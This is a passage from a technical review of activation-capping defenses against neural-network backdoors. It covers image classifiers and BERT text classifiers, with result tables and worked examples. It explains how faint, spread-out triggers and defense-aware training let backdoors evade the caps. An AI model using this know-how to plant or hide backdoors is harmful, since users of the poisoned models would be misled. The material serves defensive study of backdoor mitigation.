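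| MM-BM | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 9.9 ± 11.3 | 1.6 ± 1.2 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| MMAC | 2.2 ± 1.8 | 4.0 ± 2.5 | 4.2 ± 2.3 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 1.7 ± 1.0 |
| MMDF | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 3.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Changing the objective made little difference against these five attacks. MMAC did clearly better than MM-BM only against warping, where MM-BM's results varied so much between models that the two ranges overlap. MM-BM had a slightly lower ASR against the two patch triggers. The margin objective's main advantage was on the chessboard trigger, where MMAC's results varied widely. MMDF improved on MMAC in four of the five columns, so most of the progress since 2022 came from comparing the two networks.

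I-BAU was competitive except against the clean-label attack. Neural Cleanse did badly even though the testers gave it the target class, because it has to reconstruct the trigger and assumes the trigger is a patch.

The 2023 experiments also measured recovered accuracy. The 2024 survey of repairs criticizes the 2022 paper for leaving it out.

| Defense | Patch | Blended patch | Warping | Input-aware | Clean-label |
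|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 62.0 ± 17.8 | 25.8 ± 33.1 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 11.2 ± 9.4 | 83.9 ± 1.8 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 81.3 ± 3.5 | 86.4 ± 0.6 | 65.3 ± 12.6 | 72.1 ± 4.2 | 76.1 ± 5.8 |
| I-BAU | 85.5 ± 3.3 | 82.5 ± 8.5 | 82.0 ± 5.6 | 80.6 ± 4.3 | 57.0 ± 18.5 |
| MM-BM | 86.5 ± 1.2 | 86.9 ± 4.0 | 78.2 ± 9.4 | 79.8 ± 1.5 | 85.8 ± 1.6 |
| MMAC | 83.6 ± 3.1 | 85.2 ± 2.6 | 84.2 ± 1.8 | 81.9 ± 2.2 | 85.8 ± 1.3 |
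| MMDF | 86.0 ± 1.5 | 86.9 ± 1.6 | 85.0 ± 2.4 | 80.8 ± 2.5 | 86.8 ± 1.6 |

With caps, the networks classified 78% to 87% of the triggered images correctly, in most cases only a few points below their accuracy on clean images. The caps therefore mostly restored the true class instead of moving the images to another wrong class. The gap between clean and triggered accuracy was largest for input-aware triggers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the capped network might narrow it.

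The overfitting paper reprints these figures, so the two papers report a single set of experiments. Cheng and colleagues' 2024 comparison of eight defenses did not include MMAC or MMDF.

#### One source class, and activations without a lower limit

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks with one source class and all-to-all attacks, training five models for each combination. With the ordinary patch, MMAC left an ASR of 2.8% for one source class and 3.5% for all-to-all. With the blended patch and one source class, MMAC left 16.4%, with a spread of 9.1 points, and MMDF left 9.2%. One possible reason is that the target's margin is less unusual with only one source class, so the penalty constrains the neurons involved less.

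Another test replaced every ReLU in a ResNet-18 with a LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.1 instead of returning zero, so activations have no limit in either direction. In the first convolutional layer, the patch trigger produced both unusually low and unusually high activations. The researchers fitted a lower and an upper bound for each channel with the same margin objective. MMAC reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 4.77% and clean accuracy from 91.96% to 87.16%. MMDF reduced the ASR to 0.01% and clean accuracy to 90.07%. Recovered accuracy was 75.7% with MMAC and 78.4% with MMDF, both lower than with ReLU.

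### The price when there is no backdoor

The 2023 comparison also included clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. The last column of the table shows the average loss on the models with the five backdoors above.

| Defense | Accuracy, clean model | Points lost, clean model | Points lost, backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.41 ± 0.16 | | |
| MM-BM | 88.70 ± 0.44 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| MMAC | 87.47 ± 0.94 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
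| MMDF | 88.99 ± 0.45 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 88.87 ± 0.51 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| I-BAU | 89.30 ± 0.43 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

MMAC raises the clean classifier's error rate on test images from 8.6% to 12.5%, which is about 45% more errors, although Wang and colleagues call the losses in accuracy modest. MMAC's accuracy is close to the 86.8% that the floor allows, so a higher floor would probably reduce the loss, though it might also leave more of a backdoor in place.

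MMDF recovers part of the loss because the original network still labels every input that MMDF doesn't flag. It should recover nearly all of the loss, since a threshold of 0.005 should flag only 0.5% of clean images. But accuracy still falls by 2.4 points, so MMDF must flag at least 2.4% of them, about five times the nominal rate. Wang and colleagues warn that the rate may be off because the clean sample is small. Another likely cause is that the same images are used to fit both the caps and the distribution of S. The capped network matches the original logits better on those images than on new ones, so S is too small on them and the threshold is set too low.

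The loss of accuracy also depends on the dataset. With five clean images per class, MMAC lowered the accuracy of clean models by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on TinyImageNet. On German traffic signs, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, which nearly doubles the number of errors, and MMDF did little better at 90.4%. MMAC worked against a patch backdoor on the same dataset, leaving an ASR of only 0.1%, but a user whose traffic-sign model was clean would have lost accuracy with no benefit.

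The capping methods lower accuracy about as much on a clean model as on a backdoored one, so the loss seems to come from the caps themselves and not from removing a backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that every defense needs this control, because an accuracy drop measured only on a backdoored model combines the effect of the defense itself with the effect of removing the backdoor. They ran eight defenses, none of which caps activations, on CIFAR-10 models trained in the same way as the backdoored ones but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. Seven defenses lowered accuracy, by 0.13 points for fine-tuning up to 5.70 for I-BAU, and the eighth ruined the models. I-BAU lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points in the 2023 comparison, so a figure from one setup doesn't carry over to another.

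### Capping as a remedy for ordinary overfitting

If caps work by reducing overconfidence, they might also help a clean network that has overfitted for ordinary reasons, such as the severe class imbalance that caused false alarms in MM-BD. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) also treats imbalance as a second cause of overfitting toward one class. It proposes a detector for spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses. The detector's results did not change as the imbalance grew.

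In the 2023 paper on overfitting, Wang and colleagues first applied MMAC to imbalanced classifiers. It did not help, because one of its terms keeps the logits on clean images close to those of the original network. When that network favors common classes, its clean logits are biased, and MMAC preserves the bias.

They therefore designed a variant, MMOM (maximum-margin overfitting mitigation). It keeps the margin penalty but replaces the matching term with cross-entropy on the true labels, the loss that UNIT uses:

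cross-entropy of the capped network on the clean images + λ × (average of the largest margins found)

The clean sample must be balanced, and it had 50 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100. The researchers trained ResNet-32 networks on data with two kinds of class imbalance. In the "long tail" version, class sizes shrink steadily from the most common class to the rarest. In the "step" version, half the classes are large and half are small. The ratios are the size of the largest class relative to the smallest, and the figures are accuracies on a balanced test set.

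| Imbalance | CIFAR-10, no repair | MMAC | MMOM | CIFAR-100, no repair | MMAC | MMOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail, 100 to 1 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 40.9 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Long tail, 10 to 1 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 59.6 |
| Step, 100 to 1 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 77.4 | 39.2 | 39.1 | 37.1 |
| Step, 10 to 1 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 54.5 |

MMOM raised accuracy by 7.6 and 9.5 points under severe imbalance on CIFAR-10, mostly by improving the rare classes, but made little difference elsewhere. In the one case where it reduced accuracy, the rare classes had five training images each and the network recognized almost none of their test images. Caps can't add features that the network never learned, and they still reduce accuracy somewhat on the common classes.

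Longer training made the bias worse. After 1,000 passes through the long-tail data instead of 200, overall accuracy rose from 73.4% to 75.1%, but accuracy on the two rarest classes fell. MMOM then raised overall accuracy to 82.8%. On balanced data without overtraining, MMOM barely changed accuracy, which was 93.1% with it and 93.2% without it on CIFAR-10. It also did not improve a network trained with GCL, which adjusts the logits for class size during training, so MMOM seems to help only when there is a bias left to correct.

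The margin penalty explains little of this gain. When the researchers set λ to zero, so that only cross-entropy determined the caps, accuracy on the long-tail data was still 80.1%, compared with 80.8% at the best λ. The penalty did shift some accuracy from the most common class to the rarest, but nearly all of the improvement over 73.4% came from fitting caps to 500 balanced, labeled images. The experiments compare MMOM with two methods that act during training, but not with any other repair fitted to the same 500 images, so they don't show whether caps use those images better than, say, retraining the last layer would.

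Other repairs can also improve a clean model whose training was flawed. In the 2026 tests by Xu and colleagues, three older repairs raised the accuracy of almost unpoisoned models by an average of 1.8 points when the training schedule never lowered the learning rate, but reduced accuracy by 0.8 points when it did.

Caps can address problems other than backdoors, and their effect depends on the loss used to set them. MMAC's matching term keeps the network close to its original behavior on clean images, so its caps mainly change the response to inputs unlike the clean sample, including triggered ones. This is why MMAC can weaken a backdoor but does nothing for class imbalance, whose effects appear on clean images. Backdoors and imbalance are different problems, but both can produce a large margin, and a post-training defender can't tell in advance which one a model has. Wang and colleagues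 suggest, as future work, running MMDF and MMOM in parallel.

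## Where capping fails on images

Activation caps barely weaken one backdoor in Wang and colleagues' own experiments. Its trigger is a chessboard pattern over the whole image that brightens every second pixel by 3/255 in each color channel, about 1% of the full range, which is too faint for a person to notice. This backdoor is the main counterexample to the premise that backdoors cause large activations. It works, and it usually gives the target class an unusual margin, but it raises activations only slightly above those of clean images.

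### What the chessboard does to activations

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared caps fitted to clean images with caps fitted to triggered ones. With the noise patch trigger, the backdoor clearly needed more activation than the clean caps allowed. With the chessboard trigger, the two sets of caps were much closer, so the clean caps let most of the backdoor's activation through.

The 2023 paper plots a more direct measurement, the highest activation in each channel on clean images and on triggered ones. Wang and colleagues found that the chessboard raised these maxima only slightly above the clean values, while the patch raised them much more.

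They argue that such a small change to each pixel can't move any one activation very far. To reach a high attack success rate (ASR), the network learns to shift relatively many neurons by a moderate amount each. This is the many-neuron case described earlier, in which caps at the top of the clean range have nothing to clip.

A comparison with the single-pixel trigger supports this explanation. On a CIFAR-10 image, the single-pixel trigger changes 3 numbers by 75/255, and the chessboard changes 1,536 numbers by 3/255. As vectors, these changes have nearly the same length, 0.51 and 0.46, so their size does not explain why MM-BM removed the single-pixel backdoor but not the chessboard one. The difference is how the changes are spread out. A 3 by 3 filter covers at most five brightened chessboard pixels at a time. If its weights have length 1, the chessboard can change its output by at most 0.05,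 compared with 0.51 for the single pixel. But the chessboard is present in every window, so later layers can add up many weak responses.

This reasoning applies best to the early layers. The 2022 plot covers only the first convolutional layer, and MM-BM capped three layers close to the input. Deeper layers, where the network has already combined the weak responses, might still contain large activations. But the premise does not hold in the plotted layers, because the backdoor needs little more activation there than clean images produce.

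### Attack success after capping

The table shows the average and spread of the CIFAR-10 results across models. Without a defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.9% in the 2022 tests and 99.3% in the 2023 tests.

| Method and year | Source classes | Clean images per class | ASR | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BM, 2022 | one | 20 | 99.4 ± 0.3 | not reported | 90.4 |
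| MM-BM, 2022 | many | 20 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | not reported | 90.7 |
| MM-BM, 2022 | one | 500 | 55.2 ± 40.1 | not reported | 90.1 |
| MM-BM, 2022 | many | 500 | 53.1 ± 36.3 | not reported | 90.2 |
| MM-BM, 2023 | many | 50 | 81.8 ± 25.6 | 14.2 ± 21.6 | 88.5 |
| MMAC, 2023 | many | 50 | 26.2 ± 36.5 | 52.1 ± 32.1 | 87.9 |
| MMDF, 2023 | many | 50 | 0.45 ± 0.64 | 67.4 ± 15.7 | 89.1 |

With 20 images per class, MM-BM had almost no effect on the backdoor or clean accuracy. With 500, the average ASR nearly halved, but the spread of 36 to 40 points means the caps stopped the attack in some models and hardly affected it in others.

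The 2023 figure for MM-BM, 81.8%, lies between the 2022 figures for 20 and 500 images, as expected for 50. But the 2022 and 2023 figures come from different sets of models, and it is unclear whether the networks had the same design. The 2022 tests used ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues report the 2023 figures in two papers, naming ResNet-18 in one and the smaller ResNet-32 in the other, which is on overfitting. They also do not state which layers MM-BM capped. The caps were probably tighter in 2023, because they lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 points in 2022. The lower ASR could therefore reflect tighter caps as much as additional images.

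The models behind MMAC's average ASR of 26.2% are similarly split. A spread of 36.5 points around that average requires some models to have a very high ASR. For example, seven models at 3% and three at 80% would give about the same average and spread. A defender with one model to repair would not know whether its ASR was low or high.

MMDF nearly eliminated the chessboard attack, but the recovered accuracy was only 67.4%, compared with 81% to 87% for the other triggers in the same tests. About 32% of the chessboard images therefore received a label that was neither the true class nor the target. MMDF excludes the original network's label whenever it flags an input, so flagging a triggered image is enough to prevent the attacker's label. Recovering the correct label depends on the capped network, which still misclassifies many chessboard images.

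Two repairs that change the weights did better on this trigger than MM-BM and MMAC. In the 2023 tests, I-BAU left an ASR of 3.2%, with a recovered accuracy of 84.6% and a clean accuracy of 89.6%, using 100 images per class. I-BAU trains the network to resist small harmful changes to the image, such as the chessboard. Neural Attention Distillation left an ASR of 2.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 81.3%. Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse were less effective, leaving ASRs of 55.5% and 63.7%.

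In 2022, Wang and colleagues suggested combining caps, which leave the weights unchanged, with repairs that change them. They reported that applying Fine-Pruning after MM-BM greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of every attack, but their results table has no numbers for the combination.

### Why detection works better than capping

Caps act on each neuron separately, but many small shifts across neurons can add up to a large margin. MM-BD measures that margin, and it detected most of the chessboard backdoors on CIFAR-10.

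MMDF also benefits from small changes adding up across neurons. In the earlier example with 20 neurons, the trigger raised each activation from 1.0 to 1.5 and gave the target class a lead of 5 points. Caps of 1.3 would remove 0.2 from each neuron and reduce the lead to 1 point. The network would still return the attacker's label, but the 4-point drop would reveal the attack if clean images lost much less. MMDF left an ASR of 0.45%, so it must have flagged nearly all the triggered images that the original network assigned to the target class.

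However, on other datasets MM-BD also detected the chessboard less reliably than other triggers. It found 6 of 10 chessboard backdoors on CIFAR-100 and 7 of 10 on German traffic signs, but at least 9 of 10 for every other trigger on those datasets. PT-RED, an older detector designed for faint additive patterns, found 97% to 100% of the chessboard backdoors on CIFAR-10, compared with 87% to 90% for MM-BD.

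The margin-based repairs were also less reliable outside the main test. Each figure below is an average over five models.

| Setting | ASR, MMAC | ASR, MMDF | Recovered accuracy, MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 26.6 ± 23.9 | 6.9 ± 8.0 | 46.7 |
| German traffic signs | 19.1 ± 33.5 | 18.0 ± 31.0 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | 58.0 ± 39.9 | 4.6 ± 8.6 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 2.4 ± 0.7 | 10.0 ± 2.8 | 79.3 |

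On traffic signs, MMDF was hardly better than MMAC. The backdoor may have survived in only one model, since ASRs of 2% in four models and 80% in a fifth would give almost exactly MMDF's average and spread. In that fifth model, the caps would have barely changed the margin, so MMDF would have had nothing to detect. MM-BM did worse on the same dataset in 2022, lowering the ASR only from 99.8% to 78.2%.

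The all-to-all attack, in which every class is a target, is an exception. MMAC removed nearly all of it, even though the trigger was the same chessboard. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, but the result shows that the trigger pattern alone doesn't determine whether caps work. The network may learn the same pattern differently when it has to produce a different wrong label for each class. MMDF did worse than MMAC here because it uses the original network's label for every input it doesn't flag.

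### Attackers who know the defense

The chessboard was not designed to evade caps, but an attacker who knows about the defense could try to train the network to get around it. The developers of each capping method tested their own method against this kind of attack, always on CIFAR-10. The table summarizes the results. In the MMAC and UNIT rows, the last column shows the backdoored network's clean accuracy before the defense, which indicates how much accuracy the attacker gives up.

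| Defense | What the attacker tried | ASR after the defense | Clean accuracy before the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BM, 2022 | Reduce the target's margin | 2.3% on average | Somewhat lower than usual |
| MMAC, 2023 | Keep triggered activations below the caps | 2.5% to 53.1% | 90.0% down to 77.8% |
| MMDF, 2023 | Same attack as for MMAC | 0.1% to 5.6% | 90.0% down to 77.8% |
| UNIT, 2024 | Make triggered activations resemble clean ones | 0.7% to 1.0% | 94.3% down to 93.4% |
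| UNIT, 2024 | Make the trigger work on one class only | 0% to 4.4% | 94.6% to 94.9% |
| UNIT, 2024 | Make only the exact trigger work | 0.9% to 1.1% | 94.6% to 95.0% |

The 2022 test described earlier gives little evidence about caps, because the attacker aimed only to deceive the MM-BD detector and had no reason to keep activations low. The attack did evade the detector, and the paper's reviewers were concerned that the detector was not robust to attackers who control training. Wang and colleagues accepted the review as written.

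The MMAC test is the most relevant, because the attacker worked directly against the caps. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full control of training and access to the defender's clean images. As the attacker put more weight on staying below the caps, more of the backdoor survived, but clean accuracy fell. At the strongest setting, the ASR after MMAC was 53.1%, but clean accuracy was only 77.8%, low enough that a buyer who tested the model would probably notice.

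Results at the intermediate settings cast some doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the defense is robust. At the second-weakest setting, the ASR after MMAC was already 15.8%, while clean accuracy was 88.7%, only about three points below an ordinary backdoored network. They also measured the loss of clean accuracy for only one training procedure, and a better procedure might reduce that loss.

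This result supports the premise only in part. Clean accuracy fell, so keeping a patch backdoor's activations within the clean range seems to conflict with the ordinary task, at least in this network. But the conflict was only partial, so large activations are the easiest way for training to implement the backdoor, though not the only one.

The low ASR with MMDF is harder to interpret. The attacker knew about MMDF's detection step, but the training objective that Wang and colleagues describe was only meant to keep activations low. It does not limit how much the margin changes when the caps are on, which is what MMDF measures. The test therefore does not show how MMDF would perform against an attacker who tried to evade that measurement.

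Cheng and colleagues ran three tests on UNIT. The first used the backdoors described earlier, which the attacker trained to keep triggered activations close to clean ones, and UNIT still cut the ASR to about 1%. They argue that the triggered activations were still slightly too high and that UNIT clipped the excess. UNIT's caps may instead be low enough to clip activations in the clean range, which would stop the backdoor even if no triggered activation were unusual. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so the test is stronger evidence that UNIT works than that triggered activations are unusually high.

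In the other two tests, the attacker made the backdoor more selective. One version worked only on images from a single class, and the other only when the trigger was free of noise. The attacker wanted to force the network to rely on ordinary features, whose activations should look more like clean ones. UNIT reduced the ASR to 4.4% or less in both tests and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

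UNIT and MMAC were tested against different attacks, so UNIT's better figures don't show that it is more robust. The attacker in the MMAC test knew the caps and trained the network to keep its activations below them, while the attacker in the UNIT test tried to reduce the difference between clean and triggered activations without calculating any caps.

All the attacks on MMAC and UNIT in these tests also used patch triggers, which are among the easiest for caps to stop. Neither group tested an informed attacker who used the chessboard or another faint pattern. This is a serious gap, since an attack that needs no control over training already reached an average ASR of 26.2% against MMAC. Cheng and colleagues did not test the chessboard at all. Their method capped every layer, so such a test could have shown whether the trigger causes large activations in the deeper layers that MM-BM left uncapped.

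### Attacks that keep activations close to clean values

UNIT worked against some other faint patterns that cover the whole image, reducing the ASR of a blended noise pattern to 1.2% and that of a striped pattern to 1.7%. It may have succeeded because these patterns produce stronger local changes than the chessboard, or because it caps all the layers.

Adap-Blend, the attack UNIT performed worst against in its main comparison, includes some triggered training images with their correct labels and uses a fainter trigger in training than at test time. Both steps make the network's response to the trigger less distinct, which may explain why UNIT's result on this attack depended so much on the size of the clean sample. With a large clean sample, a defender can set caps close to the activations that clean images produce, which limits the activations the backdoor can use. With a small sample, the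 gap between clean and triggered activations seems too narrow for the caps to separate them.

UNIT did not fully remove the backdoors from two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT. Cheng and colleagues report that clean accuracy still fell by 3.9 points on both, almost twice the 2-point budget. They suspect that these attacks barely change the activations but did not test this, so it is unclear whether the result is another failure of the premise or a different problem.

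More recent attacks may make this worse. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) describes a backdoor that involves neurons throughout the network instead of a few prominent ones. Caps should work least well against this kind of backdoor, although spreading it across neurons doesn't guarantee that their activations stay within the clean range. The paper tests attacks against 17 defenses, none of which caps activations.

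### Independent tests are scarce

Most evidence on capping comes from the groups that developed the methods. The clearest outside test of MM-BM is the 2024 comparison by Xu, Gu and Sakurai, described earlier, which found an attack success rate of 10% to 29% on CIFAR-10 after the defense. As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent re-test of MM-BM, MMAC or UNIT on image classifiers from 2025 or 2026, although a paper using one of them as a minor baseline would be easy to miss. The 2025 tests of MM-BD cover the detector, not the caps.

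In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and re-tested some of the defenses in more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73% of the defenses had been tried on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the re-tested defenses did substantially worse than published claims suggested. This finding is about backdoor defenses in general, so it is a reason for caution about caps but does not measure how well they work.

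The capping papers avoid some of the faults that Abad and colleagues describe. They report run times, measure the effect on clean models, and include clean-label attacks and attackers who know the defense, which most papers leave out. But they share the reliance on small images. Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and TinyImageNet. Cheng and colleagues replaced TinyImageNet with STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes. None of the capping papers used ImageNet-1K.

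A faint pattern covers more pixels in a larger image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, a chessboard with an intensity of 3/255 has seven times the L2 norm it has on a CIFAR-10 image. The network would have many more weak signals to add up, so each neuron might need to respond even less. If so, tests on small images would overstate how well caps work on large ones, but this is only a prediction from the arithmetic.

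There is also little evidence on vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. The capping papers include only the test described earlier, in which Cheng and colleagues applied UNIT to one model with one patch trigger. After UNIT, the ASR was 5.8%, compared with 0.8% for a patch on a ResNet-18. But the transformer was pretrained on other images before it was fine-tuned on poisoned data, so the two cases differ in more than architecture. The test did not cover faint triggers such as the chessboard.

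## From upper bounds to two-sided ranges in BERT text classifiers

Most of the image classifiers in the capping experiments use ReLU, so their activations can't fall below zero. Zero usually lies inside a neuron's clean range, so a trigger can take the neuron out of that range only by raising it, and an upper cap is enough. BERT has no such floor, so a trigger can also push a neuron below its clean range, where an upper cap has no effect. BadActs, the 2024 method by Yi and colleagues, therefore gives each neuron a lower bound as well.

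### What is different inside BERT

BERT breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. BERT-base, the common smaller version, uses lists of 768 numbers and updates them in twelve successive transformer blocks. Each block mixes information between tokens, passes each token's list through a small network and adds the results to the list that came in. Classifiers usually put an extra token at the start of the text and compute the logits from that token's final list. If each of the 768 positions in a block's output counts as a neuron, taking one token's list from each block gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons.

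Each block ends with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned multiplier and offset to each position. The subtraction makes some of the numbers negative, so negative values are a normal part of the signal. Neuron activations in BERT are also spread widely on both sides of zero. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), which measures how single neurons affect a language model's output, found that most activations in three BERT-based models lay between −10 and 10.

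Layer normalization also links the neurons to each other. In an invented example, four neurons have the values 1, −1, 1 and −1, which already have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a trigger raises only the first value, from 1 to 5, the mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation 2.45, so the normalized values are 1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82. The third value has dropped from 1 to 0 although the trigger did not change it directly. An upper cap on the first neuron's output would not restore the third.

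Deletion also works differently in such a network. Setting a ReLU neuron to zero switches it off, but zero is an ordinary value for a transformer neuron. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the neurons it links to English have a negative average activation on English text, within about half a standard deviation of zero. Setting these neurons to zero therefore changes little on English text. Deleting a transformer neuron may barely change its activation, or may move it far from its usual value.

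### Triggers that are not words

In images, a trigger changes pixel values, but in text it may be a rare word such as "cf", a whole sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" inserted into a review, or the syntax or style of the whole text. With a syntactic trigger, the attacker rewrites each poisoned example to fit one sentence structure, so that "the film is dull" might become "when you watch it, the film is dull". With a style trigger, the attacker rewrites the examples in a distinctive style, such as that of an old Bible translation. Yi and colleagues tested BadActs on all four types.

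Syntactic and style triggers aren't carried by any single word, but the network still has to recognize the pattern somewhere in its blocks. Yi and colleagues argue that activations reflect features ranging from individual words to more abstract ones such as syntax. A defense that works on activations should therefore not need to know which kind of trigger the attacker chose.

### How BadActs sets the ranges

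The defender runs a small set of clean texts through the classifier and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation at the output of every block. BadActs later uses these statistics to decide which inputs look suspicious.

It then looks for a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. With an activation a, the clipped network passes on

clipped activation = min(max(a, l), u)

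A value inside the range stays as it is, and a value outside moves to the nearest bound. The bounds come from minimizing

(average squared change in the clean texts' logits) + λ × (widths u − l, combined over all neurons)

while clean accuracy stays above a floor. Without the first term, the ranges would shrink until every neuron had a constant output and the classifier gave the same answer to every text.

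Most of this comes from MM-BM, the 2022 method that shrinks upper caps under the same kind of constraint.

| | MM-BM (2022) | BadActs (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | One upper cap, shared across a channel | A lower and an upper bound for each neuron |
| What the penalty makes small | The size of the caps | The width of the ranges |
| What keeps clean behavior stable | Squared change in the logits | The same |
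| Check on damage | A floor on clean accuracy | The same |
| Inputs it clips | All | Only those a detector flags |

MM-BM's penalty pulls each cap toward zero, which makes sense for a ReLU neuron because its activations start there. But suppose a BERT neuron stays between −3 and −2 on clean texts. The penalty would lower its cap to 0 and stop, because lowering it further would increase its absolute value. A trigger could then raise the activation up to two units above its highest clean value without being clipped. Penalizing the width of the range instead pulls the two bounds toward each other wherever the neuron's activations lie, so it can close this gap.

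Wang and colleagues had already fitted two-sided bounds in 2023, to an image network with LeakyReLU, using the margin objective of MMAC. That objective is harder to apply to text because its search for large margins changes the input in small steps, and one word can't be changed into another that way. Wang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their gradient-based search might not work well on natural language, and suggested genetic algorithms instead. The MM-BM objective needs only clean examples, so it can be applied to text without a search.

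BadActs fits 18,432 bounds, two for each of 9,216 neurons, whereas MM-BM fits 256 caps for three layers of a ResNet-18. Fitting more bounds raises the risk of overfitting when the clean sample is small. Matching the original logits should limit that risk, as it does in MM-BM.

The printed formula for the clipped network leaves the output of the first block unclipped, although the list of bounds to be fitted includes those for that block. MM-BM's formula also starts clipping at the second layer, so the omission may be carried over from the earlier paper.

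### A neuron that the trigger pushes down

Suppose a neuron in a sentiment classifier has a clean mean of −0.2, a standard deviation of 0.1, and a fitted range of −0.5 to 0.1. These bounds are three standard deviations from the mean, though the optimization could choose others. The neuron feeds the "positive" logit with a weight of −4, so a lower activation makes a positive classification more likely. For one negative review, the other neurons contribute 0.5 to the positive logit, and the negative logit is 3.0. A trigger lowers the neuron's activation from −0.2 to −0.9, seven standard deviations below its mean.

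| | Activation | Positive logit | Negative logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | −0.2 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 3.0 | Negative |
| Trigger, no defense | −0.9 | 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1 | 3.0 | Positive |
| Trigger, upper cap of 0.1 | −0.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | Positive |
| Trigger, range from −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 | 3.0 | Negative |

The upper cap leaves −0.9 unchanged because it is already below the cap. No tighter cap would help, since a cap can only lower an activation.

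Clipping to the range restores the right label but not the original activation. The trigger shifted the neuron's activation by 0.7, and clipping reduces that shift to 0.3, which still adds 1.2 to the positive logit. If the trigger used two such neurons with the same weight and the rest of the example stayed the same, the remaining shifts would add 2.4 and the positive logit would reach 3.7, so the attack would succeed. Narrower ranges would remove more of the shift but would also clip activations on more clean texts.

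### Clipping only the suspicious inputs

BadActs limits that cost by clipping only inputs that look abnormal. For each text it computes the Neuron Activation State, or NAS, which is the share of neurons whose activation lies within k standard deviations of the clean mean:

NAS = (number of neurons with μ − kσ ≤ a ≤ μ + kσ) / (number of neurons)

Yi and colleagues use k = 3. A NAS of 1 means every neuron is in its normal range, so a low score is suspicious. If a text puts 400 of the 9,216 neurons out of range, its NAS is 8,816 / 9,216, or about 0.957.

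Whether a score of 0.957 is low depends on the scores of clean texts. The defender chooses what share of clean inputs BadActs may flag by mistake, 20% in the main experiments, and sets the threshold so that this share of the clean sample scores below it. BadActs runs each text that scores below the threshold through the network again with the ranges in place and uses the new label. Other texts keep the label from the first run. The table shows four invented texts with a threshold of 0.985.

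| Text | Neurons out of range | NAS | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean review | 25 | 0.997 | Keeps its first label |
| Clean review full of slang | 250 | 0.973 | Flagged and clipped |
| Triggered review, strong response | 400 | 0.957 | Flagged and clipped |
| Triggered review, weaker response | 100 | 0.989 | Not flagged, so the attacker's label stands |

A false alarm rate of 20% on clean inputs would be far too high for MMDF, which excludes the original label after every alarm. Under BadActs, a false alarm only means that the classifier processes the text with clipped activations, which usually shouldn't change the label. The defender can therefore accept many false alarms to miss fewer triggers.

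The last row shows the detector's drawbacks. The defense now stops a triggered text only if the text's NAS falls below the threshold and the ranges are tight enough to change the label. If the NAS stays above the threshold, BadActs does not clip the activations, even if the ranges would have stopped the attack. The 20% rate also holds only for texts like those in the clean sample. If users start to send texts on a new subject, BadActs may flag a much higher share of clean inputs.

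### What the score can and can't pick up

NAS counts neurons without measuring how far each one has moved, so an activation 3.1 standard deviations from its mean lowers the score as much as one 30 standard deviations away. If a backdoor worked through a single neuron, the case a simple cap handles best, its trigger would leave the score at 9,215 / 9,216, or 0.9999, and BadActs would process the text without clipping.

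The count works better when many neurons each move a little. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes backdoors from language models by editing their weights, provides some numbers for this. It studied a backdoor that changes the sentiment of answers from a version of Gemma-3-4B, a text-generating model. At one layer, the trigger moved the activations by about 39 standard deviations along a single direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons.

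A text whose activations shift by 39 standard deviations can be easy to flag but hard to repair. If the shift is spread evenly over the 768 neurons of a BERT block, and these neurons vary independently, each neuron moves by only 39 / √768, or about 1.4 of its own standard deviations. If activations also follow a normal distribution, about 5.6% of the neurons would be out of range, compared with 0.27% for a clean text. If the same thing happened in every block, the NAS would fall to about 0.944 and BadActs would flag the text. But clipping at three standard deviations would remove less than 2% of the average shift, because most of the shifted activations are still inside their ranges. The fitted ranges may be narrower and remove more, and real neurons are correlated, so the exact figures would differ.

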